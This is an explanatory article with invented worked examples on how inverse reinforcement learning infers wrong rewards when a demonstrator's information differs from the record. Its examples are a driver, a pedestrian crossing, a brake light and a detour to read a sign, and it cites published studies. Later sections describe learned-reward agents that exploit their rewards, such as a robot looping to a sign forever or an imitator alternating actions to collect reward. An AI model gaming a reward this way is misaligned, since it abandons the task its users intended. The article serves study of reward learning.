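# How inverse reinforcement learning mistakes the use of information for a preference: worked examples

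## How a reward is inferred from behaviour, and what full observation assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from a record of what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward, a number an engineer specifies to score outcomes, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. For many tasks, nobody knows how to specify that reward. Very few drivers, for example, could say how many points to deduct for a late lane change. Ng and Russell introduced IRL in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as the problem of extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The demonstrator is the person or agent whose behaviour is recorded, and the learner is the algorithm that infers the reward.

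Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and the related, older method in economics, identify route planning as the largest published application of IRL. A team working with Google Maps data estimated a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

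Behaviour is optimal only relative to what the demonstrator knows. The standard form of IRL, fully observed IRL, assumes that the demonstrator knows the entire recorded state and nothing more. But real people brake for things that no sensor logged, and they go out of their way to read signs whose contents are already in the log. Fully observed IRL can account for these actions only by adjusting the reward, so it infers a spurious reward, meaning one that the demonstrator does not have.

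### A driver at a junction

The usual setting for IRL is a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. The reward function assigns each state or action a number representing how much the demonstrator wants it. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a good policy has a high expected sum of discounted rewards. In IRL, the learner has all of this except the reward function.

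*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models taxi drivers' route choices in Pittsburgh. The states were more than 300,000 road segments, and the actions were the 900,000 possible moves at intersections. The demonstrations came from 25 taxi drivers whose cabs carried GPS for twelve weeks. The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features of a route, such as miles of interstate, miles of slow road and number of hard left turns, and the learner had to find the weights. None of these features describes the traffic on the day, which a driver can see and very likely also hears about on the radio.

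In this example, which uses invented numbers, a driver at a junction can choose the highway or the back streets. The highway takes 20 minutes when it is clear and 70 when it is jammed, which happens on one day in four. The back streets always take 30. She loses one unit of reward for every ten minutes of travel and cares about nothing else, so the highway is worth −2 on a clear day and −7 on a jammed one, and the back streets are worth −3.

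### From choices to a reward

A perfectly rational driver would take the better road every time. Real records are messier than that, so most IRL assumes a softmax rule, under which better actions are more likely but never certain. At temperature 1 the rule is

p(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a′), with the sum running over every action a′ available in state s.

Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s, is the reward now plus the reward the demonstrator can expect afterwards. Dividing every Q by a higher temperature makes the action probabilities more equal, while a temperature near zero makes the demonstrator almost certain to choose the best action.

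Dividing one action's probability by another's cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [ p(a|s) / p(a′|s) ] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′).

The left side is the log-odds of the two actions, so a learner can infer the difference in value from how often the demonstrator picks each one. On clear days the highway is ahead by 1, and the driver takes it 73% of the time. On jammed days it is behind by 4, and she takes it 2% of the time. A learner that knew the traffic and had enough days to count could recover +1 and −4 exactly from her choices. This method treats consistency of choice as strength of preference, so anything that makes a person look inconsistent will also make them look as if they care less.

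With hundreds of thousands of states, counting is hopeless, and the learner fits feature weights instead. The commonest way of doing so is maximum-entropy IRL. Many policies would use the highway as often as the drivers did. Among them the method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, on the grounds that anything less random would build in preferences for which the data give no evidence. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the algorithm out as a loop. Guess some weights. Compute the softmax policy that goes with them, working backwards from the end of the trip. Work out how often that policy meets each feature. Then move each weight by a small multiple of

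(how often the demonstrator met the feature) − (how often the model meets it),

and repeat until the differences vanish. If the drivers used the interstate more than the model does, its weight goes up. Gleave and Toyer also show that, for a reward that is a weighted sum of features, this is the same as choosing the weights that make the recorded actions most probable.

Ziebart and colleagues adopt a guarantee from earlier work that once the model's feature counts match the demonstrator's, the model does as well as the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator's true weights are. This guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the recorded features. The driver's reward is not, because the highway is good on some days and very bad on others, but the record has a single entry for "highway".

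The method assumes that the agent observes the full state, which is easy to miss. Gleave and Toyer write that the entropy they maximise depends at each step only on "information available to the agent", and explain in a parenthesis that this means the current state together with earlier states and actions. This is correct by definition in a Markov decision process, but that a taxi driver in Pittsburgh has all this information is a strong empirical claim, which the fitting loop never tests.

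### Belief and the value of information

Now suppose the driver sets out without knowing whether the highway is jammed. She has a belief, which is the set of probabilities she gives to the possible states of the world, and she gives a jam a probability of one quarter. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models decisions over time when the decision-maker sees the state only through incomplete or noisy observations. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes this restriction as a filter placed over the state. If two states look the same through the filter, the policy has to treat them the same. The driver therefore cannot take the highway on clear days and avoid it on jammed ones until she learns which kind of day it is.

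That something has a price she should be willing to pay. The value of information is how much better one expects to do by learning a fact before choosing. With h for the unknown fact,

value of information = E[ max over a of Q(a,h) ] − max over a of E[ Q(a,h) ],

where E is the average over h, weighted by her belief. The first term lets her learn h and then pick the best action for it. In the second she must pick a single action for all cases.

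The second term is easy to calculate for the driver. If she doesn't know the traffic, her best choice is the back streets, which take 30 minutes, for a reward of −3. The highway averages 32.5 minutes. If she checks the traffic first, she takes the highway on three days out of four and the back streets on the fourth, for an average reward of −2.25. The difference is 0.75, or seven and a half minutes, so she should be willing to stop for two minutes to look at a traffic map.

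This quantity is never negative for someone who chooses by expected value, since she could always ignore what she learned. It is zero whenever the fact could not change her choice. If the back streets took 80 minutes, she would take the highway whether or not it was jammed, and the traffic map would be worth nothing to her. Stopping to look at the map is an information-gathering action, one taken for what it reveals. A fully observed learner assumes the driver already knows the traffic, so it can explain the stop only by inferring that she likes lay-bys.

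### Two mismatches between the person and the record

A hidden variable is a fact that affects which action is right but is missing from either the learner's record or the demonstrator's knowledge. The two cases produce different errors, so it helps to distinguish them.

Sometimes the demonstrator sees something that the record omits. The standard example is a driver who brakes for a pedestrian the sensors missed. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors always prescribe treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else, but the dataset omits blood pressure. Benac and colleagues point out that conventional IRL might then infer that B has the higher reward and that 25% of the doctors are acting suboptimally. Under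 the log-odds rule, the learner gives B an advantage of log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for every patient, including those for whom A is clearly right.

In the other mismatch, the record contains a fact that the demonstrator does not know. Someone who makes a detour to read a sign, or checks a door before trusting it, does so because they lack that fact. Benac and colleagues distinguish their problem from partial observation, in which the decision-maker is also missing part of the state. The two mismatches also need different repairs. A better sensor would help in the pedestrian case but not in the sign case, because the record already includes what the sign says.

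### Where the error goes

Start with the fact that is missing from the record. The driver knows the traffic, h, and her policy p(a|s,h) depends on it. The learner has only the recorded state s, so the behaviour it receives is an average:

p(a|s) = Σ P(h|s) p(a|s,h), with the sum running over the possible values of h.

P(h|s) is how often each value of the hidden fact occurs with the recorded state. The second factor is what the demonstrator does when the fact takes that value. Weihs and colleagues prove the equivalent result for imitation learning, where a student copies a teacher's actions without inferring a reward. They show that a student who lacks some of the teacher's information learns the teacher's policy averaged over the missing information. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) repeats this result and adds that the student can end up strictly worse than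 it needed to be.

Weihs and colleagues give an example in which a student does badly by imitating a better-informed teacher. There are four doors. The first opens with a code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and the good one changes at random from round to round. The teacher knows which door is good and always opens it. The student doesn't know, so it averages the teacher's choices and opens one of those three doors at random. It gets −2/3 a round on average, when the door with the code would have given it 1 every time. Maximum-entropy IRL would do no better with this record. Because the teacher never opens the door with the code, the reward weight on that door keeps falling for as long as the fitting runs, and the learner infers an ever stronger dislike of the door an uninformed agent should choose.

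The Pittsburgh driver takes the highway on 0.75 × 0.731 + 0.25 × 0.018, or 55%, of days. The log-odds of that are +0.21, so the learner infers that she slightly prefers the highway. But the highway is worth 0.25 less than the back streets on average, so the inferred preference has the wrong sign. The error arises because the learner takes the log-odds of her average probability. Averaging her log-odds over the days would have given exactly −0.25.

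A machine that adopts this reward and maximises it, with no traffic information of its own, takes the highway every day and averages 32.5 minutes. A second machine that copies the softmax policy takes the highway on 55% of days, which matches the driver's feature count exactly, and averages 31.4 minutes. The driver averages 24.7 minutes because she uses the highway as often as the second machine but on different days.

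It would be some comfort if the learner's fit were visibly poor. It need not be, and the reason is a theorem. Write V(s) for the softmax value of a state, the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s,a) over its actions. The choice rule then becomes log p(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Since Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state s′, rearranging gives

r(s,a) = log p(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

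In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that, for any policy that gives every action some probability, each function V yields exactly one reward, and that the policy is optimal for that reward in the softmax sense.

The term log p(a|s) comes from the observed behaviour and is higher for actions taken more often. V(s) is the value of being in the state. It is the same for every action there, so it cannot affect the choice between them. Subtracting the last term, γE[V(s′)], which is the value of where the action leads, keeps the learner from counting the destination's value twice. If V at the far end of the highway increases by 1, the reward for every action available there rises by 1 and the reward for the turn that leads there for certain falls by γ, but the behaviour does not change.

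The freedom in V is an old and well-understood problem. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find but only n(k − 1) independent numbers in the policy, which leaves n values undetermined. One can set V to zero everywhere and take r(s,a) = log p(a|s), which Rawat and Rust call the "trivial estimator". It reproduces any behaviour perfectly but can predict badly once the roads change. Cao and colleagues show that observing the same demonstrator in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant.

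A hidden variable distorts the inferred reward through p(a|s) rather than V. If p(a|s) is an average over traffic conditions, every reward in the family explains that average, and no choice of V can recover +1 and −4 from +0.21. The choice of V only affects where the spurious reward appears, such as on the turn onto the highway or on a stretch further along. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that very mild errors in the assumed model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

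In the reverse case, the record includes the traffic but the driver doesn't know about it. She goes by average reward, which is 0.25 lower for the highway, so she takes it on 44% of both clear and jammed days. The learner therefore infers that she values the highway 0.25 less than the alternative on both kinds of day. She then appears almost indifferent to losing forty minutes on jammed days and mildly averse to the faster road on clear days.

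| Value of the highway minus value of the back streets | Clear day | Jammed day |
|---|---|---|
| What the driver actually wants | +1 | −4 |
| Inferred, if she knows the traffic and the record omits it | +0.21 | +0.21 |
| Inferred, if the record holds the traffic and she does not know it | −0.25 | −0.25 |

A machine with a live traffic feed and the rewards in the bottom row would take the back streets every day. That trip takes 30 minutes, while using the feed would bring the average down to 22.5. The 7.5-minute difference is the value of information computed above. The machine ignores the feed because it learned its rewards from someone who lacked that information.

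A reasonable objection is that softmax already allows for hidden facts, which is how economists read it. In Rawat and Rust's account, people choose deterministically but look random because each action's reward includes a small shock that the person observes and the outsider does not. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) applies this reading to drivers and recovers maximum-entropy IRL as a special case. But the softmax formula requires the shocks to follow an extreme value distribution and to be drawn independently at every step. Traffic jams meet neither condition. The highway's reward is 1.25 above its average on three days in four and 3.75 below it on the fourth, and a driver who meets a jam at one junction will probably meet it again at the next. The shocks also only give the demonstrator more information than the observer, so they can't account for a driver who knows less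 than the record contains.

### The closed cafe and the forgotten password

Steinhardt and Evans described the problem early, in an essay later reposted on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety. They were worried because researchers, most notably Stuart Russell, had proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values. Nobody observes those values directly, so the learner's answer can't be checked against them. The essay lists three things a learner can get wrong about a person: the actions open to them, their long-term plans, and the information they have. Someone who knows more than the learner assumes can look irrational while acting optimally, and someone who knows less can seem not to want something they merely failed to get.

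Suppose someone walks from their house to a cafe that has already closed. If the learner assumes the person has full knowledge, it concludes that they knew the cafe was closed and so must have wanted something else, such as a walk. An assistant working from that reward would suggest more walks and never mention opening hours. To test the inference, someone could tell the person next time that the cafe is shut and see whether they still set out.

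In another of their examples, someone takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. They may believe it works, they may have picked up the wrong pill, or they may want the side effects. The recorded action is the same in all three cases, even though the preferences differ.

These thought experiments are not fitted to data. They have force because, in practice, people judge a learner by how well it predicts. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. The true model is right 100% of the time if every detail is correct, but a few small errors would make it less accurate than the false one.

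The hardest of their cases is the forgotten password. A learner infers a person's goals from the keys they press on a laptop. The person keeps forgetting their login passwords and resetting them, so the learner might infer that they intend to reset passwords. Replacing full observation with a POMDP is not enough to fix this, because the belief in a POMDP changes as evidence comes in but does not account for the person forgetting something they used to know. People also forget some strings of characters and remember others, so a learner would need a model of this particular person's memory before it could tell whether they reset a password because they forgot it or because resetting it was their goal.

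## Worked calculation: braking for a hazard missing from the record

A driver goes over the same pedestrian crossing 100 times. On 20 of those passes a child is on the crossing, and she brakes. On the other 80 it is empty, and she drives through at normal speed. Her car logs its position, its speed and every use of the brake, but it has no sensor that can detect a child. Her reward is −1 for braking, because of the time and wear, and −100 for hitting the child. (These numbers are invented, like those for the highway.) She sees the hidden variable, whether a child is on the crossing, and responds to it correctly every time, but the learner has only the log.

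### A penalty for an empty crossing

The learner first estimates the penalty for braking. On ordinary road, with no hazard in sight, the driver brakes 1% of the time. The log-odds of braking are ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60, so under the softmax rule at temperature 1 the penalty is 4.60 in the learner's units. One unit of the driver's own penalty equals 4.60 of these units.

At the crossing she brakes on 20% of passes, and the log-odds are ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. She still brakes less often than not, but far more often than on ordinary road. If braking costs 4.60 everywhere, then something about the crossing must make driving through it unattractive:

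penalty for passing at speed = 4.60 + ln(0.2/0.8) = 3.21.

The penalty applies to every pass at speed, including the 80 over an empty crossing, which cost the driver nothing. Converted back into her units it is 3.21/4.60, or 0.70. The true cost is 0 when the crossing is empty and 100 when the child is there, so the learned figure is too high for the first case and absurdly low for the second. It is also well below the average, which is 20. (If she also braked for no reason on 1% of the empty passes, as she does elsewhere, the penalty would be 3.26, and the argument would be the same.)

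We have assumed that braking carries the same penalty everywhere. We can't confirm this from the log, because Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour leaves V undetermined. If we set V to zero, the penalty for braking is 3.00 lower at the crossing than on ordinary road, and the penalty for passing at speed is 0.21 higher. The sizes of these differences still add up to 3.21.

How the 3.21 is split matters once a machine can choose its route. If all of it is assigned to passing at speed, the machine would accept a detour as bad as 0.70 of a braking to avoid the crossing, even at four in the morning. With the other split, it would accept almost no detour. The driver herself expects to brake on one pass in five, so avoiding the crossing is worth 0.2 of a braking to her.

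### The worst of four rules

At the crossing, the learned reward gives a penalty of 4.60 for braking and 3.21 for driving through, so a machine that maximises it never brakes. The table compares never braking with three other rules.

| Rule at the crossing | True cost per pass | Cost per pass under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Brake when the child is there (the driver) | 0.2 | 3.49 |
| Always brake | 1 | 4.60 |
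| Brake at random on 20% of passes | 16.2 | 3.49 |
| Never brake | 20 | 3.21 |

Under the true reward, random braking incurs a penalty of 0.2 for the braking itself, plus 100 for each pass on which it fails to brake for the child, which happens on 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of passes. The learned reward ranks the worst rule first and the second-best last. It also gives the driver and the random braker the same score, because averaging over the hidden fact removes the connection between braking and the child.

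The penalty of 3.21 does not depend on the 100. If hitting the child carried a loss of 10,000 instead, the driver would behave exactly as before and the log would be identical. The learner is in effect measuring how often the child is there and treating that as how much the driver minds.

The learned reward also puts the machine's threshold in the wrong place. It favors braking only when the log-odds of braking are positive, which requires the child to be there on more than half of all passes. Someone who can't see the crossing should brake whenever 100 times the chance of a child exceeds 1, so the threshold should be 1%. Between 1% and 50%, the machine drives through when it should brake. At 49%, driving through has an expected loss of 49 per pass, compared with 1 for braking.

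Giving the machine a good pedestrian detector would not help either. Its reward has no term for children, so it would detect the child and drive on. A machine that copies how often the driver brakes, without maximising anything, gives the result in the third row of the table, 16.2. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a loss of this kind, equal to half the expert's reward, when drone footage leaves out a car's tail light.

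### A dislike of vans

Real logs usually contain something correlated with the missing hazard. Suppose an ice-cream van is parked by the crossing on one third of passes, and the log records it. A child is on the crossing in 50% of passes with the van and 5% of those without, which makes 20% overall, as before.

The log-odds of braking are now ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 with the van and ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 without it. With the penalty for braking held at 4.60, the learner assigns passing at speed a penalty of 4.60 when the van is there and 1.65 when it isn't. The learned reward therefore includes an aversion to vans of 2.94, which the driver doesn't have. She would drive past this van at full speed if the crossing were clear, and she does so on half of the passes with the van.

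The van does make the learned reward less dangerous at this crossing. When the van is there, braking and driving through have exactly the same learned reward. If the machine settles the tie by braking, it loses 1 on a third of passes and 5 on the rest, for an average of 3.67. That is much better than 20, though always braking would lose only 1. But the learner has also acquired a preference that can go wrong elsewhere. In January the van may stand there with its shutters down and no children nearby, and the penalty will be the same. If two streets are otherwise identical, the machine will accept a loss of up to 0.64 times that of braking once to take the one without a van.

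Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm to feed a person with a spoon. Their learner learned from comparisons between pairs of motions, which it modelled with the same exponential rule that IRL uses for actions. The comparisons depended partly on what happened to the food. The resulting robot fed the person in 97.3% of trials when the learner could observe the food, and in 4.0% when it couldn't.

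The learner had shifted the reward onto features it could observe. It gave too much weight to the distance between spoon and mouth, and it also rewarded one of the joint angles and two components of the arm's movement, which are irrelevant to the task. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, even though it couldn't observe the food either. The learner therefore needed the missing information to infer the reward, although a robot could do the task without it.

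This isn't conclusive about IRL, since Tien and colleagues generated their comparisons from a known reward and had no demonstrator choosing actions. They also found that learned rewards could depend on the wrong features even when every cause was visible, though hiding a cause makes such errors worse. In one case, most motions in the training data approached the mouth from the front, so the learner rewarded the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the head.

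### A hazard that never moves

Now replace the child with a pothole, which is there on every pass. The driver brakes for it 99 times out of 100. The log-odds are ln(0.99/0.01) = +4.60, and the penalty for passing at speed is 4.60 + 4.60 = 9.19. (If she had braked all 100 times, the best-fitting penalty would be infinite.) A machine with this reward brakes every time, which is right.

Averaging over the hidden fact does no harm here because it has only one value. The learner still gets the reason for braking wrong, because its learned reward penalises a stretch of road instead of the pothole the driver wants to avoid. This makes no difference to behaviour until the council fills the hole. The driver then stops braking, but the machine keeps braking and loses 1 in reward on each pass for no benefit. If a new pothole opens 200 metres further on, the machine will brake at the smooth patch and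 hit the new hole.

Cao and colleagues connect this problem to Lucas's critique in economics, the argument that patterns in people's decisions will shift when the policy they were responding to changes.

A wrong reward can even produce good behaviour in some new environments, which makes the error harder to notice. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward model on a small grid where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square. They gave the model the correct reward for each move, so the model did not have to infer the reward from human behaviour. It still learned the wrong rule, which was to give a high reward whenever no goal was visible, because an agent standing on the goal covers it. When they removed the goal from the picture, the model returned nearly 1. With two goals and the agent on one of them, it returned nearly 0. Yet agents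 trained on this reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even on a new grid with two goals. Exposing the error would take something like an object that deletes goals, which the agent would then head straight for.

### The brake light, where the cause is in the record

A well-known driving example resembles the crossing but has a different cause. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe two neural networks that learn to drive by copying a person's actions. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard masked out. Both networks fit the recorded driving well, but only the second can drive. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, mistaking an effect of braking for its cause.

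In the dashboard picture, the pedestrian is visible through the windscreen, so the record contains the hazard. The problem is an extra item that predicts braking more easily than the pedestrian does. The fix is to remove that item, whereas the crossing log needs the missing hazard added.

The two networks are an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also tested the effect in several standard control tasks. In the video game Pong, they printed the player's previous action on the screen, and the imitator then predicted held-out moves better but played worse. They also cite driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video-game environment. An imitator that could see the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator better than one that couldn't, but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

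Michaud and colleagues carry the example over to reward learning, where the learner comes to reward braking while the light is on. Suppose, for illustration, that the driver brakes 1% of the time when the light is off and 90% of the time when it is on. The log-odds of braking are then −4.60 with the light off and ln(0.9/0.1) = +2.20 with it on. According to Cao and colleagues, many IRL methods treat the demonstrator as short-sighted, and so read such log-odds as immediate rewards. With a discount factor above about 0.68, a machine that plans ahead using these rewards would brake once at a reward of −4.60 to turn the light on, then keep braking to receive +2.20 at every later step. It could therefore start braking without a hazard and never stop, unlike the copying network, which fails to start braking when it should.

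The two errors are related, since the pedestrian causes both the braking and the light. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, put them into a common framework but warn that the practical problems differ, because work on the brake light assumes that the hidden cause is somewhere in the observations. They also separate facts that only the expert sees, such as the child, from disturbances that neither the expert nor the imitator sees. In their airline pricing example, the experts know about seasonal events that the data omit, but nobody observes the fluctuating operating costs.

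Their remedy for the first kind is to let the imitator use the history of the trip, which may reveal the missing fact. A car that began slowing 50 metres before the crossing probably has a child in front of it. But recent history also misled the imitator in the driving experiments, so adding it to the crossing log could replace one error with the other. For disturbances hidden from both the expert and the imitator, Shao and colleagues use only older history to separate the disturbances from the expert's choices. This requires the disturbances to die out after a known number of steps.

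### Finding the child

In the crossing log, the driver does different things in what the record describes as the same situation, which is a clue that information is missing. Benac and colleagues measure this by fitting an ordinary reward, freezing it, and then looking for the smallest adjustments, separate for each trip, that would make the recorded actions look optimal. In one of their simulations, an agent turns left or right depending on a fact that the learner can't see. Ordinary IRL predicted nearly every action away from the turning point but only 67.9% near it, and the adjustments raised the second figure to 99.6%. The adjustments were also larger when more information was missing. Two turns that depended on one hidden fact needed about as much adjustment as a single turn (1.1 against 1.2), while two turns that depended on separate facts needed 2.7.

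Applied to the driver's log, the method should flag the crossing, but it couldn't identify what was missing there. It also assumes that the demonstrator is nearly optimal, so it would flag the crossing even if a careless driver braked there at random on one pass in five. It would not flag the pothole, because the driver does the same thing there every time.

The direct test is to record the hazard. A camera at the crossing would show 20 passes with a child, all braked, and 80 without, none braked. Not every pass has to be filmed. If the driver really disliked the crossing itself, she would brake on about 20% of the empty passes too, and the chance of 20 empty passes in a row without braking would be about 1%. If she has no such dislike and brakes only at her usual 1%, the chance is 82%. Twenty empty passes without braking would therefore make the penalty of 3.21 very hard to believe. The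 same comparison works for the van, using passes when the van is there but no child is. For the dashboard light, de Haan and colleagues suggest switching it on and off by hand and watching whether the driver responds.

Recording the child fixes the learned reward only for a machine that can also see children. Twenty brakings out of twenty show that the driver minds hitting a child, but give little evidence of how much. If the learner cautiously treats them as odds of 21 to 1, the penalty for hitting a child comes to 4.60 + ln 21 = 7.64. A machine that sees the child will then brake, but one that can't will multiply 7.64 by the 20% chance of a child, get 1.53, and drive on because that is less than the 4.60 penalty for braking. For it to brake, the driver would have to show odds of about a hundred million to one.

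Often nobody can add the missing item. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) uses an unrecorded speed limit as its example and concedes that including it would solve the problem but isn't an option in most settings. If the demonstrator is a program, another option is to hide the hazard from it as well. A driver who couldn't see the child would brake at every pass, and a machine that learned from her would do the same, at a cost of 1 instead of 20.

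Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *LEAD*, using the driving simulator CARLA. Their original expert program had access to the simulator's full state and braked for road users that the student network's sensors couldn't detect. They restricted the expert to what the student could sense, and also made it drive more cautiously in rain and darkness and around nearby hazards. The expert drove as well as before. The student's score on a set of long routes, which combines distance completed with penalties for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1. On a second benchmark of short routes, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The student copied actions and didn't infer a reward. Nguyen and colleagues also changed the expert's visibility and caution together, so we can't attribute the gain to visibility alone.

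That option isn't available with human drivers, and the pothole is there on every pass, so there are no passes without it for comparison. The learner needs data from after the repair to determine whether the driver still brakes.

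## Worked calculation: a detour to read a sign

The driver at the crossing knew something that her car did not log. In this example the record instead contains a fact that the demonstrator lacks. A walker stands at a junction, and her goal is three steps away, to the left or to the right with equal chance. If she turns the wrong way, she walks three steps to a dead end, three back and three to the goal, which makes nine. Guessing therefore takes six steps on average. One step off the junction is a sign that gives the direction. Reading it adds two steps, one there and one back, so the whole walk takes five. She loses one unit of reward per step and wants only to arrive. (These numbers are invented too.)

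If someone told her the side for free, she would walk three steps instead of an average of six, so the value of information is three steps. Reading the sign adds two steps, so it saves her one step on average. If she were already 70% sure of the left, guessing left would be wrong on 30% of walks and add six steps each time. Knowing the side would then save her only 1.8 steps on average, less than the two steps the detour adds, so she should skip the sign. The detour shortens her average walk only if her chance of guessing wrong is above one third.

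### A liking for the sign

The learner has a record of 100 walks, with the walker's position at every step and the side the goal was on. The walker read the sign on 95 walks and guessed on the other 5. Fully observed IRL assumes that she knew the goal's side from the start of each walk, which would make the detour a waste of two steps. The learner can then explain the detour only by inferring a reward for standing in the sign's cell.

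Set the cost of a step to 1 and the temperature to 1, and allow at most one visit per walk. A direct walk is then worth −3, and a walk with the detour is worth −5 plus the reward for the cell. The log-odds of the detour give

reward for the sign's cell = 2 + ln(0.95/0.05) = 2 + ln 19 = 4.94.

The true value is 0. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) describes the same error in a simulation. An agent moved towards a light because the light helped it locate itself, and a learner that assumed full observability mistook these trips for a desire to be in that part of the room.

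Two or three of the five guesses will have gone the wrong way, which is a small clue in the record that something is wrong. A walker who knew the side would choose nine steps over three with odds of e⁻⁶, or about once in 400 walks. The learner has to treat these wrong turns as noise, even though they all happen on walks without the sign.

### The robot that keeps going back

Now suppose a robot that already has the goal's location is given this reward and can visit the sign any number of times. Each round trip from the junction to the sign subtracts 2 and adds 4.94, for a net gain of 2.94. Going to the goal subtracts 3 and ends the walk. The robot therefore keeps moving between the junction and the sign and never goes to the goal.

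If the reward applied only to the first visit, the harm would be much smaller. The robot would read the sign once, learn nothing from it, and arrive in five steps instead of three.

Similar loops can occur in imitation learning. Some methods train a classifier to tell the demonstrator's actions from the imitator's, and reward the imitator for actions that look like the demonstrator's. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers an ideal classifier that gives a fixed positive reward for each action matching the demonstrator's and nothing for any other. An agent close to finishing its task can alternate matching and non-matching actions to stay where it is. It then earns the reward on every other step forever, instead of on each of the few steps that remain. At a discount factor of 0.99, the loop earns more total discounted reward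 than finishing the task whenever fewer than 70 steps are left.

Behaviour leaves V undetermined, so many different rewards fit the same walks, but none of them is harmless for a robot that can return to the sign. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards that engineers add to speed up learning, and traced some well-known bugs to additions that are not "potential-based". A potential-based addition assigns a number to every state and pays the agent the change in that number at each move. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) credits Ng and colleagues with proving that such additions never change which policies are optimal. Without discounting, the changes on any round trip add up to zero. Choosing a different V makes an addition of this kind, so the learner can move some of the 4.94 from the step onto the sign's cell to the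 step off it, but the round trip still gains 2.94.

### One reading, never two

The learner could instead allow repeat visits when fitting the reward. One more visit multiplies the probability of a walk by x = exp(reward − 2), so the probability of exactly k visits is (1 − x)xᵏ, and the mean number of visits is x/(1 − x).

These formulas hold only when x is below 1. At a reward of 4.94, x is 19, and the sum 1 + 19 + 361 + … grows without limit. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the sum over paths can fail to converge even when every state has a negative reward, but that the best-fitting weights give a finite sum if the recorded trips ended after finitely many steps.

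Maximum-entropy IRL matches the mean of 0.95 visits per walk, which gives x = 0.95/1.95 = 0.487 and a reward of 2 + ln 0.487 = 1.28. The fitted model gets the average right but the pattern of visits badly wrong.

| Visits to the sign in one walk | The walker | Model with at most one visit | Model with repeat visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 51% |
| One | 95% | 95% | 25% |
| Two or more | 0% | ruled out | 24% |

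In the repeat-visit model, only 51% of the walks that visit the sign visit it exactly once. The chance that ten such walks in a row would each visit it only once is about 1 in 800, and the walker has made 95 single-visit walks.

The model fails because it has no memory. IRL typically assumes a stationary policy, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes, meaning that the demonstrator's action probabilities are the same every time she is in a given state. This learner treats the junction with the goal on the left as a single state, whether or not the walker has read the sign. Leaving aside the wrong guesses, she stands at the junction 195 times in 100 walks, 100 times on arrival and 95 times on her way back from the sign. She heads for the sign 95 of those times, or 48.7%, which is the value of x. But she does so 95% of the time on arrival and never on the way back. Whether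 she has read the sign is a hidden variable, and the learner averages over it as it averaged over the traffic.

She never goes back to the sign because the first reading makes her certain of the side. The value of information then drops from 3 to 0, while the penalty for the detour stays at 2. If she went because she enjoyed the view from the sign, she could enjoy it again on the same walk. That pleasure might fade, but it is unlikely to vanish after exactly one visit on every walk and return in full on the next.

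The pattern is strong evidence of a search for information, but it isn't proof. Someone who posts a letter each day in a box beside the junction also goes there only once a day. Forgetting can produce the opposite error, because a walker who forgets what she read may go back to look again, like the person in Steinhardt and Evans's essay who keeps resetting passwords. A walker who remembers the directions doesn't need to go back. *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (2025) describes a robot that approaches directional signs, reads them and stores the directions on its map. It converts "left" and "right" into compass directions, so the stored directions still apply when the robot is somewhere else.

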